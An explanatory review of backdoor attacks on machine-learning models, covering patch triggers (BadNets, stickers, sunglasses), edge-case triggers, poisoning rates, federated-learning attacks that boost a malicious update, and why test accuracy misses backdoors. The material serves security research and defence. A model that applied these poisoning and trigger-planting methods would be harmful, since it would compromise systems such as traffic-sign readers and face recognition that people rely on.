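# Patch and Edge-Case Backdoor Triggers in Machine-Learning Models: How They Work and Why They Are Hard to Detect

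## What a backdoor is and why normal testing misses it

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input has a particular property, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its users expect. For example, a backdoored model that reads road signs for a self-driving car recognises stop signs and speed limits about as well as a model without a backdoor. But when a stop sign carries a certain sticker, it outputs "speed limit", and the car may continue through the intersection. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this case and demonstrated a working version. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts the BadNets attack as the first backdoor poisoning attack, meaning one that plants the backdoor through the training data.

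The sticker is a patch trigger, a fixed mark or object that someone adds to an ordinary input. An edge-case trigger is a rare kind of input that occurs naturally, such as a car in an unusual colour, for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Developers' usual tests miss both kinds, for slightly different reasons.

### Classifiers and training

Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier based on a neural network takes a picture as a long vector of numbers and returns one probability per label; the label with the highest probability is its answer. In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ by a matrix of weights, adds a constant term and applies a simple non-linear function:

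$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The entries of $a_i$ are the layer's activations. A late layer's activations are the network's internal representation of the input. Several backdoor detection methods examine this representation.

Developers collect a training set of inputs with their correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from those labels. The algorithm treats every label as correct, so if someone has labelled a stop sign "speed limit", it adjusts the weights to fit that label too. Afterwards the developers measure the network's accuracy on a test set, also called a validation set, which they kept out of training.

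### A formal definition

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack made through the training data. The attacker starts with a clean training set $S$ and a poisoning budget $\alpha$, the largest share of $S$ they may alter. They split $S$ into a part to poison, $S_P$, with $|S_P| \le \alpha |S|$, and a part to leave unchanged, $S_C$. A trigger function $\tau$ then poisons each example in $S_P$. In the paper's illustration, $\tau$ adds a small red square to a picture and sets its label to "dog". The poisoned examples $P = \tau(S_P)$ replace the originals.

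Write $\mathrm{Perf}(A \to B)$ for the average performance, on the examples in $B$, of a model trained on $A$. For a set $S'$ of inputs that interest the attacker, the attack has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{Effectiveness:}\quad \mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S'))\ \text{is large}$$

$$\text{Imperceptibility:}\quad \mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$$

Since $\tau$ changes the label along with the picture, good performance on $\tau(S')$ means the model answers "dog" when given a picture of a horse with a red square. The imperceptibility condition concerns the model's accuracy on clean inputs, not whether a person could notice the square.

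Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, also require that a patch leave the true label unchanged. If $h^*$ gives the correct label of every input, then $h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$. The patch may be clearly visible, but if a sticker turned a stop sign into a real speed-limit sign, "speed limit" would be the correct label and there would be no attack.

A function that modifies inputs fits edge-case triggers badly, because there the attacker modifies nothing when the model is in use. Gu and colleagues have a looser formulation that covers both kinds. They take any function that maps an input to 1 if it has the trigger property and to 0 if it does not, and require the backdoored model to differ from an honestly trained one wherever the value is 1. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also starts from such a yes-or-no function,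 $V$, and puts separate limits on two errors. With $B(x) = 1$ when the hidden behaviour appears on input $x$, a successful backdoor satisfies

$$\Pr[B(x)=0 \mid V(x)=1] \le \varepsilon_1 \qquad \Pr[B(x)=1 \mid V(x)=0] \le \varepsilon_0$$

So the backdoor rarely fails on a triggered input and rarely activates on an ordinary one. Measuring these two error rates separately matters when triggers are rare. If one input in 100,000 carries the trigger, a model with no backdoor differs from $V$ on only 0.001% of inputs, so a single pooled error rate would make it look like a near-perfect backdoor.

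### Measuring success

Experiments report two numbers that correspond to these conditions. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, with $f$ for the model and $T$ for the operation that applies the trigger, they are

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y] \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

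where $x$ comes from the test set, $y$ is its correct label and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the target label, the answer the attacker wants. A third number, the poisoning rate, describes the attack's size: poisoned examples divided by all training examples.

Judging whether a backdoor attack worked requires both clean accuracy and attack success rate. A model without a backdoor can also have high clean accuracy. Kaneko points out that a model that gives the target label to every input has a perfect attack success rate. With ten equally common classes, however, its clean accuracy would be 10%, so no one would deploy it.

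The attack success rate also depends on which test inputs are counted. An average over the whole test set includes inputs whose correct label is already the target label, so with ten balanced classes, an accurate model that ignores the trigger would score about 10%. Manoj and Blum avoid this by counting only inputs whose true label differs from the target, which is the cleaner choice. A success rate of 12% could mean a real but weak backdoor under their convention, but almost nothing if the whole test set is counted.

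### Who could plant one

The weakest attacker can only supply training data. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails from outsiders. In Manoj and Blum's example, an attacker contributes spam that contains a small watermark, such as an unusual character, and is labeled "not spam". The filter still catches ordinary spam but lets watermarked messages through. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong. Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels. For instance, anyone can submit files to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus tools label them. An attack under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning, and each poisoned example has a label that looks correct. NIST considers this restriction more realistic and notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

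An outside trainer has far more control. Training a large network is expensive, so many organisations pay someone else to do it. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues analyse, the customer specifies the network's structure, receives the finished weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. The trainer can alter the data or the training settings, or set weights directly, as long as the result passes. Even close supervision may not prevent a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, for certain learning algorithms, a trainer who uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data can still plant one by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

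The publisher of a pretrained model is in a similar position, but may never deal with the victims. Developers often download an existing network and retrain part of it for their own task, which takes much less data and computing than training one from scratch. They can check the network's accuracy before and after retraining, but they usually cannot check how the publisher trained it.

The fourth possible attacker is a participant in federated learning, a method for training one model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it with phones in mind, since typed messages and private photos are useful for training but too sensitive to collect. In each round a central server sends the current model $w$ to a random group $S$ of participants. Participant $i$ trains it further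 on local data and sends back the result, $w_i$. The server combines the results by federated averaging:

$$w^{\text{next}} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\, w_i = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples participant $i$ holds, and $n_S$ is the total for the group. A phone with 200 of the 20,000 examples in a round has a weight of 1%. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses the right-hand form, which writes the same step as the old model plus a weighted average of the participants' changes.

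In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe a malicious participant who controls their local data, their local training procedure and the weights they send back to the server, but not the averaging rule or other participants' training. The server never receives the training data, and some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. This protects honest users' privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, the most obvious place to look for a bad contribution.

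It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST judges poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass emailing campaigns against Gmail's spam filter; and manipulated ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal scanning service. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, and NIST does not describe a hidden trigger in any of these cases.

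### Related failures

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). That paper showed that a carefully computed change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can arbitrarily change a network's answer even when nobody has tampered with its training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that someone making an adversarial example finds a place where the model's existing boundary between classes is badly drawn and pushes an input across it, whereas a backdoor attacker moves the boundary. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares what each attacker searches for, which is a similar input in an adversarial attack and a model with similar outputs in a backdoor attack.

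A patch attacker has to interfere twice, once during training and again when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore rate patch backdoors as strictly weaker than adversarial examples, which need only the second step. A natural trigger reverses this comparison. If the backdoor responds to a feature that already occurs in the world, innocent users will set it off and the attacker never needs to alter an input. NIST's taxonomy fits this case poorly because it describes backdoor poisoning as requiring control of both training and test data. Fixing adversarial examples would not necessarily fix backdoors, because, as Gu and colleagues observe, neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat some inputs differently as a result.

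Other poisoning attacks aim to make a model perform worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning. An early example flooded a spam filter's training data with spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block real messages. This kind of damage shows up in standard performance figures, so developers can usually detect it. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, wants those figures to stay unchanged.

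False correlations can also arise without an attacker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers instead of medical signs, and image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags. As in a backdoored model, an irrelevant mark determines the answer, and Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell the two cases apart without further assumptions. They may affect testing differently, though. An accidental correlation usually runs through all the data, including the test set, where it can make the model look better than it is, whereas an attacker's patch is absent from the test set.

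### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in each input with probability $p$, and a test set contains $n$ independently drawn inputs. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is $(1-p)^n$.

For a patch the attacker designs, $p$ is effectively zero and the probability is 1. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used one or more bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They had verified that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean image contained the trigger. When the attack aimed to give a triggered digit one particular wrong label, the backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes 0.05 points below it. A customer checking accuracy against a reasonable threshold would have accepted the backdoored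 networks.

Edge-case triggers do occur naturally, so here the test set's size matters. Take an input that turns up once in 100,000 and a test set of 10,000:

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

So nine times out of ten, a test of 10,000 inputs contains none that trigger the backdoor. In most of the remaining cases it contains exactly one, and the extra error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is right 95% of the time, random sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.22 points on a test of this size, roughly twenty times the backdoor's effect.

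A larger test set is more likely to include one of these inputs, but each error then has less effect on the measured accuracy. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the developers would need about 300,000 examples, and a single error among 300,000 changes accuracy by roughly 0.0003 percentage points. The expected loss of accuracy is therefore at most $p$, or 0.001 percentage points, however large the test. Christiano and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a backdoor, which allows the altered function to differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs but requires it to differ on the trigger. Accuracy over the whole distribution can then change by at most $\varepsilon$.

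The calculation also assumes that the test set is a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Often it is not. Wang and colleagues describe edge-case inputs as unlikely to appear in either the training or the test data. But a deployed service that handles ten million inputs a day would receive about a hundred of the one-in-100,000 kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for language models without any attacker, since a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still produce dangerous answers once it processes billions of requests.

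Accuracy on the training set doesn't help detect a backdoor either. The model has learned to give the poisoned examples the labels the attacker attached, so they count as correct answers. Manoj and Blum note that the error is low on both the corrupted training set and clean test data.

The attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but measuring it requires inputs that contain the trigger, which the attacker has. A defender who does not know the trigger has to search for it or look for traces of it in the training data and the model's internal representations.

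## Patch triggers: a fixed mark or object added to the input

A patch trigger can be a single bright pixel, a printed sticker or a pair of sunglasses. Abbasi and colleagues count patches among the most intuitive and widely studied triggers in computer vision. Patches are also the easiest triggers to define exactly, because one short formula covers nearly all of them.

### The mask formula

Suppose $x$ is the original image, $p$ is a second image of the same size that contains the patch, and $m$ is a mask that marks where the patch goes. The triggered image is

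$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

Each letter stands for a grid of numbers with one entry per pixel (three per pixel in a colour image), and the dot multiplies two grids position by position. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0 and is replaced by the patch's pixel where the mask is 1.

Take a grey image three pixels wide and three pixels high, in which 0 is black and 1 is white. The patch is one white pixel in the bottom right corner:

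$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.3\\0.5&0.9&0.6\\0.1&0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix}\qquad m=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad p=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The corner pixel becomes $(1-1)\times 0.2+1\times 1=1$. For the other eight pixels the formula reduces to $1\times x+0\times p$, so they keep their values, and the zeros in $p$ are only placeholders:

$$x'=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.3\\0.5&0.9&0.6\\0.1&0.7&1\end{pmatrix}$$

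Mask values between 0 and 1 mix the two pictures. With a mask value of 0.5 in the corner, the pixel would become 0.6, halfway between the original and the patch. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the common version of the formula, with $m$ as a scaling parameter of this kind. An attacker who mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image creates an overlay, which researchers usually call a blended trigger.

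A patch changes an image less in total than an overlay does, but its largest change to any single value is greater. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The changes to all the values in an image added up to an average of 13.2 for the patch and 230 for the overlay. The largest change to any single value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for the patch and 0.19 for the overlay.

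Under the formula, a patch cannot work if $p$ has the same values as $x$ wherever the mask is 1, because then $x'=x$ and the image carries no trigger. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, came close to this case when they put black squares in the corners of handwritten-digit images. Those corners are mostly black already, and the attack success rate stayed low.

### BadNets

Gu and colleagues conducted the founding study. In their experiment on handwritten digits, they ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of correct digit and target digit. One network, for example, classified a triggered 1 as a 5, and another classified a triggered 7 as a 2. The networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their accuracy on clean images barely changed.

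Gu and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the network should read every triggered digit as one higher. The network has to recognise the digit, detect the bright pixel and combine the two. An attacker free to choose the network's structure could build this from three networks: one that reads digits, one that reads them with shifted labels, and one that detects the pixel and chooses between the other two. A customer who had specified the structure would notice the extra parts, so the researchers tested whether the customer's own network could learn the same behaviour. It did, with an average error of 0.56% on triggered digits. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of an honestly trained network.

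Recognizing digits is an easy task, so the second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. The network had to find each sign in the picture and classify it as a stop sign, a speed limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues trained one network per sticker to classify a stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign.

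| | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean accuracy, speed limits | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

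Gu and colleagues conclude from the average accuracies that all three networks would pass a validation test. The accuracies on individual classes make that less certain. For the network trained with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the average fell by only 2.9 points. Speed limits were also the class that lost the most accuracy with the other two stickers, and "speed limit" was the target label. There was only one network per sticker, so some of this could be chance variation between training runs. Still, the drop in speed-limit accuracy would have given a customer reason to question the bomb network, and a customer who checked only the average might have missed it.

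A sticker can also confuse a network that has no backdoor, for example by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues tested this in a variant of the attack meant to make the network mislabel any sign carrying the trigger. The yellow square reduced the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's fell to 1.3%. The clean network still recognised 81.3% of the stop signs with the square, so it misclassified at most 18.7% of them as speed limits. The backdoored network in the main experiment misclassified 90.3% of them that way.

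All of these stickers were digital. To test a real one, the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one reported picture of one sign shows that a trigger learned from edited images can work on a real object, but not how often it does.

#### Neurons that respond to the trigger

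The networks in these experiments are convolutional. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to a particular pattern. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that seemed to detect only the trigger, but they found none in the first layer of the traffic-sign networks. They suggest that this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network needs several layers to detect a sticker.

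Gu and colleagues then averaged each neuron's activation in the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered images, and compared the two. On average, three groups of neurons were active when the sticker was present and inactive when it was not, while the rest hardly changed. They describe these neurons as firing "if and only if" the trigger is present, but a comparison of averages can't establish that, because an average can hide exceptions in individual images. Still, the difference was clear enough to give later researchers something to search for inside a suspect model.

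#### Transfer to Swedish signs

A backdoor can also survive retraining because of these neurons. In the last BadNets experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish traffic signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract shapes and textures, and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs, with five classes instead of three.

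The resulting backdoored network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A Swedish network made from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and 2.5 points in the other. Because the backdoored network was more accurate on clean signs, a user comparing the two on ordinary test images would have chosen it.

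After the transfer, the attacker could no longer choose the network's answer, because retraining had discarded the layers that linked the trigger to a particular label. The trigger only made the Swedish network make more mistakes. The study's abstract reports a larger drop in accuracy, 25%, but that figure comes from a deliberately strengthened version of the attack that also lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

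### How few poisoned examples are enough

In 2017, Gu and colleagues thought it notable that their digit attack worked when only 10% of the training images carried the trigger. The 2026 benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues used far fewer triggered images. They trained the same type of network on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs). The results below are for a BadNets-style patch.

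| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, 0.3% poisoned | Attack success, 0.3% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.2% | 59.1% | 94.0% | 99.97% |
| Imagenette | 87.7% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 100% |

With 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned (0.3%), the patch worked every time, and clean accuracy matched the unpoisoned network's to the first decimal place. At this rate, a blended trigger did worse than the patch on all four datasets, with success rates from 94.8% on CIFAR-10 down to 73.5% on Imagenette. At the higher rate, the patch also reached 100% on CIFAR-10 with two other network designs, including a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from the convolutional networks of 2017.

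The lower figure for Imagenette may be due to the dataset's small size. It has fewer than 10,000 training images, so 0.3% of it is under 30 images. The network learns from individual examples, and a low rate in a large dataset can still supply many of them.

Low poisoning rates also make poisoned examples hard to find by eye. If 0.3% of the training examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a $0.997^{100}\approx 74\%$ chance of containing none. An inspector would need to look at about 1,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise that a mislabelled picture with a small square on it was not just an ordinary labelling mistake.

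Patches do not always work this well. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks with three types of trigger, at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 2%, and in many of their settings a patch failed almost completely. The main difference from the 2026 benchmark is probably how much of the network the victim trained. Abad and colleagues started from existing networks and mostly retrained only the last layer, which limits the network's ability to learn a new pattern. The attack success rate on AlexNet, an older network, was near zero until they made more of its layers trainable. They conclude that the attack is more effective when the victim trains a network from scratch or leaves many layers trainable.

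They also found that, once a patch can work at all, its size has more influence than the poisoning rate. No position was best on every dataset, and the effect of colour depended on both the dataset and the network. So the rate an attacker needs depends on the dataset, the network and the patch, and a defender cannot name a share of poisoned data low enough to be harmless in every case. Clean accuracy almost always stayed within one percentage point of the honest network's, and the largest drop was about two points.

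### Physical objects as triggers

To add a digital patch, an attacker must alter the image after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. A physical object does not require this access, because the attacker can wear it or leave it in view of the camera. To test physical triggers on face recognition, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) built what they believe was the first large dataset of its kind for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven inexpensive items: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 included one of these items.

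For each item, the researchers labelled some of the photographs showing it with a target person's name and added them to the training set. They then retrained the last layers of three existing face-recognition networks and tested them on the remaining photographs. They repeated this with each of the ten volunteers as the target. A network with no backdoor gave the target's name about 10% of the time, which is the expected rate when one photograph in ten shows the target.

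On VGG16, one of the networks, six of the seven items had success rates between 98% and 100%, while earrings reached 69%. Wenger and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% for everything except earrings, with a negligible effect on clean accuracy, but their detailed figures are a little less uniform. White tape reached 81% on a second network, DenseNet. Sunglasses left clean accuracy at 99% or 100% on all three networks, but the dot stickers lowered it to 90% on two of them, a ten-point drop that would be hard to miss in a test, and the tattoos had a similar effect.

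These attacks worked when poisoned photographs made up 15% to 25% of the training set, compared with 0.3% in the digital benchmark. Most of the difference comes from the size of the dataset. Wenger and colleagues trained on 80% of their 535 clean photographs, so a 25% poisoning rate corresponds to roughly 140 poisoned photographs, close to the 150 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

They also tested attackers with less control. In one experiment, they mixed their volunteers' photographs with those of 65 public figures. The attacker could alter only the volunteers' photographs, and the target was one of the public figures. The attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time with five of the six remaining items, and 68% of the time with white tape. In another experiment, they trained the network on faces with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in digitally, then tested it on people wearing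 real ones. The real items worked about as well as the pasted ones. This larger sample supports the result BadNets got from a single photograph of a Post-it note, at least for two large items.

#### Why earrings failed

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well, so size was unlikely to explain the earrings' weaker results. Wenger and colleagues suspected position. They mapped which parts of a photograph most influenced the network's answer and found that the network relied on the middle of the face, even when the person wore the earrings. To test this, they edited the photographs to move the items. Earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Moving the other items off the face lowered the success rate from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

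Clean accuracy also fell, from 100% to between 90% and 93%. A likely reason is that when a network barely detects the trigger, the poisoned examples are effectively ordinary faces with wrong names, and the network can fit those labels only by becoming worse at recognising faces. If so, a badly placed trigger makes the backdoor unreliable and also causes a loss of accuracy that shows up in ordinary tests.

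#### Objects that are already in the picture

Taking thousands of photographs is slow, so the same group later looked for suitable ones in public image collections. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, a preprint later published as *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear next to many others. They found jeans beside guitars and motorcycles, chairs beside books and lamps, and chain-link fences in front of tigers and wallabies. An attacker can turn the shared object into a trigger just by changing the labels of those pictures, without pasting anything in or taking new photographs.

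The backdoors were weaker than the ones in the face study. Averaged over three triggers from Open Images, the networks gave the target label for 68% of triggered pictures. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for a network without a backdoor. The backdoors may have been weaker partly because the trigger objects varied more in appearance. The face study used one particular pair of sunglasses, whereas jeans differ in colour and cut, and a picture may show only part of a pair. The researchers note that their method assumes all instances of an object look fairly alike.

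Another drawback of common objects, for an attacker, is that they activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues excluded hands, eyes and people from their list of triggers for this reason. Jeans are only somewhat better, because an ordinary test set of street photographs would include many of them, and each would likely cause an error. The 72% figure leaves out these errors because it counts only pictures without the trigger.

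### Angle, distance, light and placement

In the mask formula, the attacker sets the patch's exact position and pixel values. The attacker has much less control when the patch is a physical sticker seen through a camera. A sticker 40 pixels wide at five metres is about 20 pixels wide at ten metres and covers a quarter of the area. If the surface turns 60 degrees away from the camera, the sticker appears half as wide. Shade or glare changes its colours, and the camera's position determines where it appears in the frame.

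A small shift in a patch's position can make the attack much less reliable. In an experiment in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), moving the patch two or three pixels from its position in the training images reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping the image left to right, which moves the patch to the opposite side, reduced it to about 1%. These networks had learned to respond to the patch mainly at its training location.

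Sunglasses and bandanas have high success rates despite this because they are worn in a consistent place on the face. Sunglasses always sit on the eyes, and a face-recognition photograph usually has the face in the middle. Wenger and colleagues also used standard training methods that shift, rotate and mirror the images, so the network saw each item in many positions. They describe their photographs as mostly well lit and taken from straight ahead. Their study is therefore good evidence for cooperative settings, such as a door camera, but weaker evidence for a face in a crowd.

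Image quality was less of an obstacle than geometry. When Wenger and colleagues blurred or compressed the test photographs, or added noise to them, sunglasses and bandanas still triggered the backdoor at levels of distortion that made the network start to misidentify ordinary faces. For some smaller items, the attack's success rate fell roughly in step with the network's accuracy. A camera poor enough to stop the backdoor would therefore often be unusable for face recognition as well.

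Object detectors, which locate and name every object in a scene, face more variation than a door camera does. Liu and colleagues found that a patch learned in one corner succeeded only about 4% of the time, averaged across positions in the whole image. Their own attack, which used a mug as the trigger, worked at varied positions, sizes and viewing angles. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, criticise earlier attacks on detectors for a lack of physical testing and report that their attack carries over better from edited images to real objects. In *CIS-BA* (2025), where the trigger is the way objects interact in space, success fell by only 5% at extreme angles and longer distances. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, report high success in attacks on robots with triggers as ordinary as an inverted cup or an open drawer.

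The newer results show that the 2021 patch was fragile because of how those networks had learned it. The surroundings still matter, and Abbasi and colleagues still describe physical triggers as sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

### Is a hat or a mug still a patch?

A yellow square on a stop sign is an obvious addition, but researchers classify triggers inconsistently when the object could naturally be there, such as a hat on a person's head or a mug on a desk. Abbasi and colleagues separate patches, which are localised and often visible patterns, from semantic triggers, which are natural attributes or accessories, but their survey lists glasses under both.

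The mask formula alone is too broad to define a patch. If the mask is 1 everywhere and $p$ can be any picture, the formula can turn any image into any other, so everything counts as a patch. The definition excludes something only if the attacker must choose the patch before knowing which image it will go on. A hat meets this requirement reasonably well, because the same hat can go on Alice or Bob and looks much the same on both. Removing it leaves an ordinary photograph with the same correct name. A mug on a desk also qualifies, provided the correct label stays the same. If "mug" is one of the classifier's labels and the mug is now the most prominent object in the picture, "mug" may be the correct label.

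A real object used as a trigger is only loosely "fixed", because the network learns what the object looks like, so similar objects can also set off the backdoor. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) demonstrated this in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, first presented in 2021, using networks with backdoors for particular hats, masks, bow ties, false moustaches and sunglasses. They searched a separate collection of similar accessories, such as a different model of red sunglasses, for items that would set off each backdoor. The best match for each network worked 94% of the time on average. If an attacker uses one pair of red sunglasses as the trigger, many other pairs will therefore probably work too, including some that belong to strangers.

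Jeans are harder to classify as a patch trigger. They resemble a patch because they can be separated from the rest of the picture and work across many classes. But no attacker added them, and unlike a designed patch, they are common enough to appear in a clean test set. Calling jeans a patch describes how the trigger relates to the image but gives little indication of how easily a developer would come across it.

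The inverted cup is not a patch trigger, because the cup was already in the scene and turning it upside down sets off the backdoor. There is no added object to remove, and the change in the pixels depends on which cup it is and where it stands. A car in a rare colour is not a patch trigger either. The colour is part of the car, so removing it would not uncover an ordinary picture underneath.

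## Edge-case triggers: rare natural inputs given a wrong label

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label green cars, which are rare, as birds while still recognising other cars. They call this a semantic backdoor because the trigger is something already in the scene, so nobody has to edit the picture. Two years later, Wang and colleagues argued that an attacker does best with a kind of input that almost nobody else has, and they called the result an edge-case backdoor.

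### Green cars, racing stripes and striped walls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated federated learning by dividing CIFAR-10's images among 100 participants, ten of whom trained the model in each round. They tested three triggers that already occurred in the dataset: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). Only the attacker had images with the trigger, all labelled "bird".

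A single malicious participant backdoored the joint model in one round by enlarging their update so that averaging would not dilute it. The model then labelled almost all the triggered test pictures as birds, with no loss of accuracy on its main task. However, the researchers made those pictures by rotating and cropping only three photographs per trigger, so the result is weak evidence about green cars in general.

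An attacker who changed only the training data failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. Over 100 rounds, such an attacker had to control about 20% of the participants to match one who controlled 1% and also altered the update.

The same study attacked a model that suggests the next word as someone types. For instance, a user who entered "pasta from Astoria is" would see the suggestion "delicious". Eight malicious participants out of about 80,000 were enough to make the model suggest the attacker's word half the time.

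Innocent users can also set off a natural trigger, so an attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates can choose a trigger that does not otherwise occur, such as a hat that nobody else has.

After the attack stopped, training by honest participants gradually erased the backdoors. The backdoor for striped walls outlasted the one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars looked more like the honest participants' own pictures, so honest updates overwrote the wrong label sooner. Backdoors triggered by common sentence openings such as "like driving" also faded faster than those triggered by unusual ones. Three kinds of picture and ten sentences are too few to confirm this explanation, but Wang and colleagues built their attack on the same idea.

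### A definition based on probability

Wang and colleagues start from $P_X$, the probability distribution of the inputs. They call a set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ a $p$-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x)\le p\quad\text{for every }(x,y)\in D_{\text{edge}},\ \text{with } p \text{ small and above zero}$$

This definition covers only the examples and puts no condition on their labels, so a set of rare pictures with correct labels also qualifies. The attack begins when a malicious participant gives those pictures a target label and tries to make the joint model learn it while keeping the model accurate on ordinary data.

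$P_X(x)$ has to mean a probability density, the amount of probability per unit of volume around $x$. If it meant the probability of the exact image $x$, the condition would exclude almost nothing. If brightness is continuous, every individual image has probability zero. If brightness comes in 256 steps, a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels can take $256^{784}$ forms, and practically any particular image, however ordinary, has a probability far below any sensible $p$.

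However, a density depends on the units of measurement. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density of every 784-pixel image by $255^{784}$, roughly $10^{1887}$, even though the images themselves stay the same. A value of $p$ is therefore meaningful only for a specified scale.

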